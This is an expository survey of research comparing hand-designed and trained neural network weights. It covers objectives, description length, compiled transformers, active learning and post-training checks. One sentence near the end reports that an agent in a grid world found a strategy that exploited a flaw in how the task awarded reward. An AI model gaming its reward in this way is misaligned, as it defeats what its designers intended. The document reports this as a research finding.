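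Before comparing solutions, they removed the usual symmetries of ReLU networks by rescaling each network's hidden units to minimize the sum of squared parameters and putting each layer's units in a standard order. Even so, among a million random pairs of trained networks, no pair had matching parameters. Most pairs were 6 to 8 apart in parameter space, and the closest were about 4 apart. The designed parameters were about 10 away from the trained ones.

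The trained networks also all lay on one side of the hand-built network, and the directions from it to any two of them were at most about 53 degrees apart. Gamst and Walker point out that this is normal in a space with so many dimensions, because three points drawn at random there tend to form a nearly equilateral triangle, with angles close to 60 degrees.

They also looked for the path between the design and a trained network along which the loss stays lowest. From the trained network, the loss is almost flat for most of the way and the output hardly changes. The teeth appear only near the design, where the loss drops steeply. An optimiser that follows the slope therefore gets almost no guidance until it is close to the design.

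To measure how close to the designed parameters training must start to reach an exact fit, Gamst and Walker added random noise of size 0 to 2 to those parameters and retrained, 4,096 times. The largest noise was only a fifth of the distance from the designed parameters to a typical trained network. Gradient descent sometimes returned to an exact fit, though less often as the noise grew. Adadelta never did, however small the noise. Gamst and Walker suspect that Adadelta keeps making small, partly random movements, so it is unlikely to be exactly at a minimum when training stops.

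A larger network did come very close to the sawtooth. Gamst and Walker give its size as ten layers of ten units in one place and 15 layers of 15 in another, but even the smaller size would give it 1,021 parameters for 320 points. This result fits the earlier findings that larger networks are easier to train, though it comes from a single run.

Gamst and Walker consider the failure useful because it smooths away rapid variation that would often be noise. It is still a problem for a designer who wants the sawtooth. They also explain why a hand-built target can be unusually hard. Random and trained networks tend to compute smooth functions, which another network of the same size can match fairly easily, while a person can build functions that training would rarely reach. A failure on such a function shows that search can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary tasks.

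### Networks written from a specification

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, compared designed and trained networks on a wider range of tasks. A language model wrote the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, without any training data. The researchers proved that 12 of them give the right answer on every input in a stated domain, though they first had to correct a constant in one of the 12. On ten tasks, they also trained the same architectures by gradient descent, after trying several learning rates and two widths, with and without weight decay.

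Training failed completely on the Luhn check, the rule that detects mistyped card numbers. The rule doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and requires the sum of all the resulting digits to be a multiple of 10. The hand-built network has 31,298 parameters and is correct on all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. Networks trained on 10.24 million numbers scored between 49.3% and 51.0% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

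The rule is hard to learn because no part of it is useful by itself. For any 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible values for the remaining digit makes the number valid. A network that uses only 15 digits therefore can't predict validity at all, so it can't learn the rule piece by piece. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for a family of similar checksums, the gradient at any given weights is almost the same whichever checksum produced the labels. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly imply failure on one fixed rule, though it is consistent with what they saw.

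On another task, the trained network failed because of its training data. The hand-built network gives the correct day of the week for every date from 1600 to 2399. The same architecture, trained on dates from 1900 to 2099, was right on only 6.7% to 15.4% of dates in other centuries, where guessing would give 14.3%. The inputs that represent those other centuries were zero in every training example, so the examples contributed nothing to the gradients of those inputs' weights. More dates from the same two centuries would not have helped. Replacing the century inputs with a single number, which did vary in training, lowered accuracy on the other centuries to between 0.6% and 2.9%.

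Bhattacharjee and colleagues had earlier claimed that gradient descent could not find the rule for Sudoku, where the network that checks a filled grid has 177,878 parameters. They withdrew the claim after every network trained with a lower learning rate, weight decay and 30,000 steps of fresh grids was right on every kind of test grid. A failed search may therefore only mean that nobody has tried the right settings. Some caution is also warranted about the sawtooth result, because its runs, though numerous, used only one size of network and two optimisers.

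Small errors can also build up when a network repeats the same calculation many times. On a maze task, trained networks four times as wide as the hand-built one got about 99% of the cells right in 10×10 mazes but less than 0.2% in 30×30 mazes. Recurrent networks that read strings can fail in the same way.

### A recurrent network that counts

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a network for strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The source adds another pair of letters with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, so the correct probabilities are known.

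Their network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a separate memory. Each number c in the memory changes at every step by the rule

c → f·c + i·g.

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the new content g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous output. An output gate then controls which parts of the memory affect the prediction.

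The hand-built LSTM has three memory numbers. It sets the inputs to f and i at 127, which makes both gates effectively 1, so each step adds g to each memory number. For one memory number, g is 1 after an a and −1 after a b, so it counts the a's that no b has matched yet. The other two stay at 1, and the output gate uses them to indicate that the latest symbol was the start marker or an a. After a b, the output gate lets only the counter through. The network then predicts another b if the counter is positive and the end of the string if it is zero.

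The network is correct for every n, except that its final layer can't output a probability of exactly zero and instead gives each impossible symbol a probability of about 1/16,000.

Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the number of strings, the starting weights, the penalty, dropout, the stopping rule and the random seed. They selected the network with the lowest loss on validation strings. Its training loss was 0.358 per symbol, equal to the hand-built network's to three digits. It was right up to n = 72 and failed from n = 73, where it began to accept strings with one b missing. Across all n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

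The longest training string had n = 21, and the validation strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71. Validation could therefore rule out any network that failed at or below n = 71, but the selected network failed just above n = 71.

One of its memory numbers worked as an imperfect counter and ended slightly below zero. A gate just under 1 is enough to cause this. If the inputs to f and i are 10 instead of 127, both gates are about 0.99995, and the counter ends a string at about −0.000045·n² instead of 0. This error is hardly measurable on the training strings, but it grows from −0.02 at n = 21 to −0.24 at n = 73 and −1 at n = 148, where the network fails because the counter reaches zero with one b still to come.

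### Counting the training data

The LSTM has 108 parameters, 96 in the memory cell and 12 in the output layer. Twelve of them are redundant because each gate has two sets of biases that are always added together. With n between 0 and 21, there are at most 22 distinct training strings, far fewer than the number of parameters.

But the network makes a prediction after every symbol. The 22 strings have 253 different beginnings, each with its own correct prediction, so by this count there are more examples than parameters. Even if all 253 predictions were exactly right, they would not determine what the network predicts at n = 73.

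Comparing the objectives gives a more complicated result here than it did for the sawtooth. The hand-built network and the selected one have almost the same training loss. Another network, trained with no penalty and no early stopping, reached a slightly lower training loss of 0.357, but its test accuracy was only 65%. Its loss was lower than the correct network's because it fitted chance patterns in the training sample, so the problem here is the objective.

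Penalizing large weights makes the objective much worse for the hand-built network. When the penalty is the sum of squared weights, its loss is about 372,000, compared with 420 for the selected network. Much of this gap comes from the designer's choice of 127. If the designer had chosen 10, the sum of squares would be about 3,600, still well above 420, and the counter would leak as just described. A sigmoid gate gets closer to 1 only as its input grows, so any penalty on weight size works against accurate counting.

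### The description-length objective

Lan and colleagues therefore tried an objective based on description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. It is the sum

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with the help of the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so |D:H| is the ordinary loss measured in bits. The new part is |H|, which replaces the penalty on large weights.

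Every weight is written as a fraction. The sign takes one bit, and the numerator and denominator each take 2L + 1 bits, where L is the number's length in binary digits. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50000, takes 57 bits although it is smaller. The much larger weight 127, or 127/1, takes only 19 bits. Penalizing the number of bits discourages the network from storing accidental details of the sample in the later digits of a weight, which a penalty on the weight's size does little to prevent.

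By this measure the hand-built LSTM scores about 3,920 bits and the selected one about 5,880. Since their losses on the data are almost identical, nearly all of the difference comes from the weights.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Gradient descent produces weights with long decimals, and even after Lan and colleagues rounded them to fractions with denominators of at most 1,000, most still needed long encodings, as they would in a correct trained network. Adding a little random noise to the hand-built weights would also lengthen their encodings while hardly changing the predictions.

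The same problem affects Lan and colleagues' map of the objective around the hand-built network. They moved the weights in two random directions and found the lowest description length at the original weights. When they used penalties on the size of the weights instead, the lowest point was elsewhere. But almost every random movement turns simple fractions into complicated ones, so the map provides little evidence about rival networks that also have simple weights. They accept that such a rival could have a better score and worse performance, though they think it unlikely.

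### Genetic search from correct networks

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) asked what training does when it starts from a correct network. They used six artificial languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, matched brackets of one kind, matched brackets of two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they had a small recurrent network whose predictions matched the true probabilities.

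The description length can't guide gradient descent, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score well on the objective. In one experiment it started only from copies of the correct network and could change only weights and biases. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible loss:

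| Language | Description length | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested sums | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| English fragment | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

On the two simplest languages, the choice of objective made almost no difference. On the harder ones, the networks selected without the description length were clearly worse than the correct network they started from, even though their training losses were lower. The poor results therefore came from the objective rather than from a failure of the search.

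The English fragment shows why the description length gives a different result. Without a penalty, the search saved 74 bits on the 500 training strings, but the network's own description grew from 870 bits to 2,610. Under the description-length objective, nobody would accept 1,740 extra bits to save 74. (The unpenalised search did have a limit of three times the correct network's description length, to stop networks from growing indefinitely.)

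When the algorithm could also add and remove units and connections, penalties on the weights did worse than description length on the simple languages too. On aⁿbⁿ, the excess loss was 11.4% with a penalty on squared weights, 13.0% with no penalty, and 0.1% with description length.

The exact size of the large percentages means little. Many of these networks gave probability zero to a symbol that then occurred, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each such zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so each mistake counted as 33 bits. A smaller replacement would have made the percentages larger. The mistakes are still real, since these networks rule out strings that belong to the language.

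The description-length objective didn't always keep the network correct either. For two kinds of bracket, the wider search shortened the network's description from 579 bits to 327, but the new network predicted slightly worse, with an excess test loss of 2.0%. Encoding the 500 training strings took about 9 more bits, while describing the network took 252 fewer. At that rate, the correct network would give the shorter total description only with more than about 14,000 training strings. The network selected for the English fragment also gave probability zero to a legal symbol.

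The test is also partly circular. Abudy and colleagues took three of the networks from earlier work that trained networks on description length, and found the one for single brackets by genetic search with that same objective, so it is not surprising that the objective tends to keep these networks. The networks for nested sums and the English fragment, which they built by hand for this study, are better evidence. On nested sums, the search shortened the network from 967 bits to 635 without losing accuracy, and on the English fragment from 870 to 552 with a small loss of accuracy.

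### Gradient descent from correct networks

For three of the languages, Abudy and colleagues had correct or nearly correct networks that gradient descent could train. They ran Adam from these starting points for 1,000 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The excess test losses, again in per cent, were:

| Language | At the start | No penalty | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
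|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Every run made the network worse, but usually only slightly. Without a penalty, the loss rose by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and on aⁿbⁿ the training loss fell by about 3 bits. Sampling error alone could produce a gain of this size. Adjusting one probability to match the frequencies in the sample saves about half a nat, or 0.7 bits, so a network could save 3 bits by adjusting about four.

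The larger changes come from runs with a penalty, and Abudy and colleagues set its strength to 1 without trying other values. That is a heavy penalty for networks whose squared weights sum to between 105 and 1,656. The table doesn't show how far a network would move under a much weaker one.

The runs were also too short to show where training ends. Adam rarely moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one step, so if each pass was a single step, no parameter can have moved much more than 0.1 in total. On aⁿbⁿ, the sum of squared weights fell only from 719 to 708 despite the penalty. The experiment therefore shows the direction training first moves in, but a longer run could have ended much further from where it started. Abudy and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

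On aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the description of the network's weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524, while its test loss increased by only 0.1 percentage points. The length of the description measures how complicated the fractions are, not how much the network has changed. If a weight changes from 1/2 to 0.5003, its description grows from 9 bits to 57, although the network may compute almost the same function.

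Together, the experiments support the claim by Abudy and colleagues that a correct network need not be a minimum of the usual objectives. They give much less support to the idea that gradient descent quickly ruins such a network, because the severe damage in the first table came from a genetic algorithm, which can make large jumps.

### Transformers with compiled weights

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each position in a sequence can draw on information from other positions. Writing a transformer's weights by hand is laborious, but a compiler can produce them from a short program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) used a compiler called ALTA to test whether the objective or the search is at fault.

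The task was parity, which means determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The compiled transformer reads one position per layer and flips a stored bit if that position holds a one. Shaw and colleagues trained other transformers from random weights on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, minimizing either the ordinary loss or a form of description length that gradient descent can minimize. They tested these transformers on strings of 21 to 40 symbols.

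| Starting weights and objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random, description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled, description length | 870 | 0.0 | 100% |

The compiled weights score far better than the trained ones on both parts of the description-length objective, but training did not reach them. The same thing happened on a simpler task, where a two-layer network only had to copy its input. This is an important qualification to the results of Lan and colleagues and Abudy and colleagues, because an objective with its minimum at the right solution is of little use if the optimiser can't get there.

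The ordinary loss has a different problem. The transformer trained on it needed only 25 bits to encode all 100,000 training labels, so its loss could hardly fall further, yet it did little better than guessing on longer strings. The compiled weights would have a slightly lower loss, but the difference is so small that it does little to move training towards them. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training that starts from the compiled weights, so it doesn't show whether such training would damage them.

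Other researchers use compiled or hand-written weights to answer different questions. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to imitate, layer by layer, the internal signals of a transformer compiled from a program. This transfers an algorithm to a network that already does something else, but doesn't test whether the compiled transformer would stay correct if it were trained.

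*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) studies small game-playing networks whose weights a language model wrote from the rules. It also tests PPO, a standard method for learning from rewards, including variants that preserve the written structure or take only small steps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that training the same architectures from scratch or with PPO did far worse than writing the weights. However, the games reward only success or failure on a whole level, so they are a poor test of how training and written weights work together. The PPO experiments also leave out supervised fine-tuning, which would train the written weights further on labelled examples.

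Ordinary training can sometimes find a simple program, so failure to find the designer's algorithm is not inevitable. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of compiling. They rewrote small trained transformers as programs in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do, then looked for a small part of each program that was enough to reproduce the behaviour. They often found short, readable programs, but this result concerns only transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training.

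### XOR networks inside a larger network

In an informal series of experiments, researchers first trained a network with two hidden sigmoid units on XOR. Most runs ended with three of the four cases right. When they added a third hidden unit, the first run got all four right, and the network still did so after they removed one of the hidden units. Two hidden units were therefore enough to solve XOR, but training found the solution much more easily with a spare unit. In 20 further runs with three hidden units, about 70% of the networks contained a complete two-unit solution.

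In an experiment they ran only once, they then copied three trained XOR networks into a larger network and trained it on all three tasks. The internal structure stayed the same, and when they took the three parts out again, each still computed XOR.

This result doesn't contradict those of Abudy and colleagues, because the training data were different. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a training set that contains all of them has no sampling error for the network to fit, whereas a set of 500 strings from an infinite language always has some. The XOR parts also only had to be correct at the corners of the square, so the test could not have detected a change in what they compute between the corners.

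## What can make the fitted function the intended one

The remedy for a mismatch depends on its cause. If the data don't determine the function, the designer needs more examples or better chosen ones. If the optimiser or the architecture biases training towards the wrong fit, the designer can restrict what training may change. If the objective is wrong, the designer can replace it. Every remedy except a better search adds information about the intended function that the original examples did not contain, and that information can be wrong.

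### Enough examples to fix the function

For some networks, a finite number of examples determines the function on every input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for activation functions that are analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces them exactly near each point. Tanh and the sigmoid are analytic, but ReLU is not. If such a network has q parameters, then for almost any 2q + 1 inputs, two parameter settings that give the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on every input. For the nine-parameter XOR network with sigmoid units, 19 inputs are enough.

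The number 2q + 1 comes from counting pairs of parameter settings, which form a space of 2q dimensions. Each new input usually removes one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions but agree on every input so far. After 2q inputs only isolated pairs can remain, and one more input removes those. Sarangi and colleagues construct cases in which 2q − 2 inputs are too few, so the bound is nearly as low as it can be.

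The theorem holds for almost any choice of inputs, but some of the exceptions occur in practice. In the two-weight model, five inputs are enough by the formula, but if all five are multiples of (1, 2), they don't determine the weights. The theorem also assumes that the fitted function matches the labels exactly, and even a very small training error can leave more than one function possible. For example, sin(x) and its polynomial approximation are both analytic and nearly agree between −π and π, so a training error of 0.01 isn't small enough to distinguish them there.

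For ReLU networks no finite set is enough, even with perfect labels. Suppose that the training inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three hidden units can compute

100·[ReLU(x − 0.52) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.58)],

which is zero at every training input and rises to 3 at x = 0.55. However closely the designer spaces the inputs, a narrower spike fits between two of them. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee instead. For a ReLU network with L layers and q parameters, on the order of L·q·ln q random examples make it likely that every network that agrees on them is close to the intended one on average. The average is over inputs from the same source, so the guarantee allows narrow spikes and errors outside the training range.

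Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, find that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of parameter space where the function determines the parameters up to swaps and rescalings of hidden units. In that region, the number of independent directions that change the function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the ReLU version of the XOR network, this number is seven, the upper limit given earlier. Fixing such a function therefore takes at least seven independent equations, and the corners of the square supply only four.

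### Recovering a network from its outputs

Someone who can ask for the intended function's output at any input can identify the function much better than someone with a fixed training set. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reviews methods that reconstruct a ReLU network by searching for where its hidden units switch on. For example, if we hold x2 at 0.3 in the designed network for |x1 − x2| and vary x1, the slope of the output changes at x1 = 0.3. If we hold x2 at 0.6, it changes at x1 = 0.6. The hidden units switch along the line through those two points, x1 = x2, which gives their incoming weights up to scale. The slopes on either side then give the outgoing weights.

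Other methods train new networks, called students, on the outputs of a known network, the teacher. One teacher in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) had eight inputs, hidden layers of four and two units, and one output. The students had eight times as many units in each hidden layer. The method keeps the hidden units that recur across ten students and prunes the others. It recovered this teacher with one extra unit, and a larger teacher with three hidden layers with two extra units.

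The pruned networks had a loss at least 100 million times lower than the best of ten students trained at the teacher's own size. The spare parameters helped the search, as they did for XOR and the sawtooth, and pruning then removed them. This method suits a designer who already has a correct network, since that network can label any input without error. It doesn't help when the search fails at every size tried, as it did on the Luhn check.

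A designed network can also supply targets for its hidden units. For analytic, strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, each unit's output determines the weighted sum it received, so the weights can be found by solving linear equations. Sarangi and colleagues show that the number of inputs needed then depends on the width of the widest layer, not the number of parameters. For the XOR network, the number of inputs falls from 19 to three, except at special parameter settings. But these targets fix the designer's mechanism as well as the function, and most designers need to fix only the function.

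### Choosing examples by disagreement

When labels are hard to obtain, the choice of inputs matters more than their number. In the two-weight model, the fits (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (5, 0) all output 5 at the training input (1, 2), so more labels at that input would not distinguish between them. At (2, −1) they output 0, −2.5 and 10. If the designer labels that input 10, the equations w1 + 2·w2 = 5 and 2·w1 − w2 = 10 have one solution, (5, 0).

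Query by committee, a method that *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) credits to Seung and others, fits several models to the same labelled data and selects the input on which they disagree most. Once that input is labelled, the method adds it to the data, refits the models and repeats.

A common score for classifiers is the vote entropy, which is the sum of −s·ln s over the classes, where s is the share of the committee that votes for a class. A committee of four that splits evenly between two classes scores 0.69, a three-to-one split scores 0.56 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The members may differ in their starting weights, training settings or the part of the data they see, according to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025).

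In the two-weight model we can calculate where a committee will disagree. Suppose gradient descent starts each member from independent normal weights with standard deviation s. The members then differ only along the null direction, and their outputs at (x1, x2) have a standard deviation of

s·|2·x1 − x2| / √5.

This is zero at every multiple of (1, 2). Among inputs of a given length, it is largest in the direction (2, −1), so the committee selects an input whose label determines the weights.

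But if every member starts from (0, 0), they all end at (1, 2) and agree on every input. There is then no input to ask about, even though the examples still allow other functions. A small committee can also miss a disagreement by chance. For the threshold unit with inputs 0 and 1, only AND and x1 fit the three examples used earlier, and they differ only at (1, 0). About 77% of random fits compute x1, so five random fits all compute the same function about 27% of the time.

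*Activized Learning* (2011) describes a stricter rule, which keeps every candidate that fits and obtains a label only where two of them disagree. Where all the candidates agree, their shared answer must be correct if the intended function is one of them. Otherwise it can be wrong. For example, if the only candidates are multiples of x2, the example (1, 2) with target 5 leaves just 2.5·x2. The rule then obtains no more labels and outputs 0 at (1, 0), where the designer wanted 5. Noisy labels can also eliminate the intended function, and the rule needs changes to handle them.

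Disagreement measures how informative a label would be to the committee, but *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) points out that the most informative label need not be the one that most improves prediction. A committee can choose inputs for labelling that never occur in use. Still, *Ensemble deep learning* (2021) reports a result by Beluch and others in which ensembles of networks chose examples significantly better than either a single network with random units switched off or a method that chose inputs by their positions alone.

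### Freezing parameters and penalising changes

A designer who trusts part of a network can freeze it and train only the rest. If the hidden units of the XOR network stay fixed at ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), training can change only the two outgoing weights and the output bias. The corner (0, 0) then forces the bias to be 0, and the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) force both weights to be 1. These three examples determine the function on the whole square, whereas all four did not when every parameter could change.

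The fourth corner can reveal a mistake in the frozen part. If the designer writes ReLU(x1 − 0.9·x2) for the first unit, fitting the other three corners gives an output of 0.1 at (1, 1), where the target is 0, so the training error cannot reach zero. Other mistakes still allow an exact fit. With ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.1), an outgoing weight of 1/0.9 matches all four corners, but the output at (0.5, 0.4) is 0 when it should be 0.1. More examples inside the square would reveal this mistake, but training could not correct it while the unit stayed frozen.

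A softer constraint is a penalty on the distance from the designed values, λ·((w1 − 5)² + w2²). This penalty and the training error are both zero at the design, so neither moves the weights away from it. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights from (5, 0) towards (0, 0), so they end near (1, 2).

If the design is slightly wrong, say (4.8, 0.3), its output on the training example is 5.4 instead of 5. With a very small λ, training ends at the exact fit nearest to the design, which is (4.72, 0.14). Training corrects the error along (1, 2) but leaves the error along the null direction unchanged. The output at (1, 0) moves from 4.8 to 4.72, slightly further from the intended 5. Plain gradient descent starting from the design ends at the same weights, so in this case the penalty has no benefit over starting from the design.

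The penalty is more useful against sampling error. In the earlier example, the design correctly gave an event a probability of 0.30, but the event occurred in 320 of 1,000 draws. A penalty with the weight of 1,000 draws keeps the fit at about 0.31 instead of 0.32. If the design is wrong and the event's true probability is 0.35, the same penalty keeps the fit near 0.325 after 1,000 draws, but the fit rises to almost 0.35 after 100,000. The penalty's influence fades in this way only if the designer adds a fixed penalty to the total loss. If the designer adds it to the average loss instead, a wrong design keeps distorting the fit however many draws there are.

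Abudy and colleagues found that their penalties damaged correct recurrent networks, but they measured the size of the weights from zero and did not try this alternative. Its drawback is that it also penalises rescalings of the weights that don't change the function. Penalising changes in the network's outputs avoids this problem, but it amounts to adding training examples whose labels come from the design.

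### Building a known property into the inputs

Periodic input features, which let a network continue sin(x) correctly beyond its training range, are another constraint from the design. Aguilar and colleagues tested the same remedy on other laws. One was Kepler's third law, by which the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a weighted sum of the logarithms of its distance and its star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested on 481 planets further out. The other two tasks in the table are a simulated chemical reaction, whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations, and the function x², for which they trained on inputs from 1 to 2 and tested from 2 to 10. The figures are percentage errors outside the training range:

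| Task | Linear regression on suitable features | Network on the same features | Network on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's law | 3.8 | 60.9 | 79.0 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.0 | 16.9 | 24.4 |
| x² | 3.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 |

Suitable features made linear regression accurate but helped the networks much less. Logarithms bring new inputs closer to the training inputs, but unlike the periodic features, they still require the network to extrapolate, and nothing makes it continue in a straight line. The designer has to choose features and a model that suit each other.

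Errors in the features can make predictions less accurate, as they did in the earlier task with several periodic inputs, where the frequency was 10% too low. Even so, the error outside the training range was 0.258, less than half the 0.554 of a network without periodic features. But a partly correct design can be worse than using no periodic features. When four inputs interacted and Aguilar and colleagues gave periodic features to only some of them, the error was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 when none had them.

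Learning the property from data instead is unreliable. In another experiment, networks had to label each position in a sequence, and the labels repeated with a fixed period. When the inputs included features with exactly that period, three kinds of network had average errors of at most about 0.2% on later positions. With every other encoding of position, the errors were between about 5.5% and 99%. Some of these encodings had adjustable frequencies that could have matched the period, but training did not reliably find it.

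A network with the correct features still needs enough data. In the task with periodic inputs, the number of examples needed grew roughly as 4^n, where n is the number of inputs. By that rule, four inputs need about 256 examples and eight need about 65,000.

### Trainable description lengths

Using description length as the objective adds the assumption that the intended function is short in a particular code. Whether that is true depends on the code. In the fraction code that Lan and colleagues used, with zero written as one binary digit, the intended weights (5, 0) take 18 bits. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3) also fit the examples exactly but take only 16 bits each, so all three rank above the intended weights. If the code lets a network omit an unused weight without using any bits, (5, 0) takes 11 bits and (0, 2.5) takes 13, and the intended weights become the shortest exact fit.

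The search takes a lot of computation even when the code suits the task. Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per run of their genetic search, whereas their gradient-descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer. They call for smooth substitutes for description length that gradient descent can minimise.

In 2025, Shaw and colleagues built a method for counting the bits needed to describe a transformer's weights. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the number of bits depends on how far that distribution departs from a shared distribution, the prior. A weight that the network doesn't need can keep the prior's distribution and add no bits. The prior is a mixture of bell curves, and training adjusts their positions and widths together with the weights.

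The mixture matters because it can encode common weight values in fewer bits. Suppose a weight must equal 1 to within about 0.001. If the prior is a single bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1, encoding the weight takes about 10 bits. If the prior has four equally likely narrow peaks, one of them at 1, it takes only 2 bits. Networks that reuse a few values, as compiled networks tend to, therefore take fewer bits to encode.

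The objective gives short solutions a good score, but the optimiser did not find such networks from a random start, as the parity results showed. Shaw and colleagues looked for the reason in the simpler copying task and found that the prior had collapsed to a single peak, whereas the hand-set solution used several narrow ones. They suggest this as one possible cause, and other ways of training might prevent the collapse.

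The theory behind the objective guarantees that, as transformers get more layers and longer inputs, the shortest description approaches the best that any computer program could achieve, up to a constant. Because of this constant, the guarantee implies little about small networks, as with the proof by Ebtekar and colleagues.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies a code that works with ordinary training. The network predicts each example after training only on the earlier ones, and the code's length is the total number of bits needed to encode the examples using these predictions. The regret is how many more bits this takes than encoding the examples with the final network. The paper proves that the regret can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, if that length is measured against the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm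 produces. By this measure, a network has a short description if training often reaches it. The regret is therefore useful for studying what training has learned, but it doesn't favor a designed network over a wrong one that training reaches more easily.

### Checks after training

The most common check is to test the network on held-out examples from the same source as the training set. This can expose a network that has memorised its training examples, as it did for the determinants. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 held-out examples, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that source is below 0.1%. But the held-out examples provide the same kind of evidence as the training set, so the check is weakest where the training examples do not determine the function. D'Amour and colleagues find that underspecification is common in pipelines that rely mainly on this check.

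A held-out set can also miss failures on rare inputs. The LSTM that Lan and colleagues selected failed on strings with 73 or more a's. Their data source produces such a string less than once in a hundred billion draws, so no ordinary held-out set would contain one.

**Tests outside the training range** can distinguish functions that agree within it, provided someone knows the right answers there. The test inputs can be close to the range. Suppose two candidate functions have a root-mean-square gap of ε within the range, and their difference grows at a rate of at least r beyond its edge. Aguilar and colleagues show that the gap is then at least ε in a strip of width √3·ε/r just outside the range. For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip is about 0.17 wide, and the gap is larger in a wider strip. A test in such a strip can still miss a failure further out, as validation on longer strings did for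 the selected LSTM.

Comparing networks trained from several random seeds needs no labels, so it is easy to do, but it fails when every seed leads to the same wrong function. A deliberate search can reach fits that retraining misses. Huang and colleagues applied their walk through the set of fits to an agent in a simple grid world and found a strategy that collected a comparable reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task awarded it. A designer can steer the walk towards any measurable property, so they could steer it to change the output at a chosen input as much as possible. If that output changes while the training outputs stay the same, the training data don't determine it. If it doesn't change, the walk may have missed the fits that disagree.

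**Reading the mechanism** of a small ReLU network can catch errors that no finite test would find. Two hidden units divide a two-dimensional input space into at most four pieces, and the network computes one linear formula on each. Comparing these formulas with the intended function covers every input, including those in a narrow spike. In the third XOR setting described at the start, the weights show that the network's output depends on x1 + x2 and not on x1 − x2.

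Looking only for the expected mechanism can easily lead to a misreading. In the memory task, some of the networks that Huang and colleagues reached remembered the right values without the eight fixed points one might search for, or any others. Unfamiliar weights also don't prove that the function is different. Grillo and Montúfar construct ReLU networks with no unnecessary units whose parameters can change continuously, beyond rescaling, without affecting the output. An approximate description, however, can miss a real difference in function. Describing the LSTM as "a counter" would be right about its mechanism but would miss the small leak that makes it fail.
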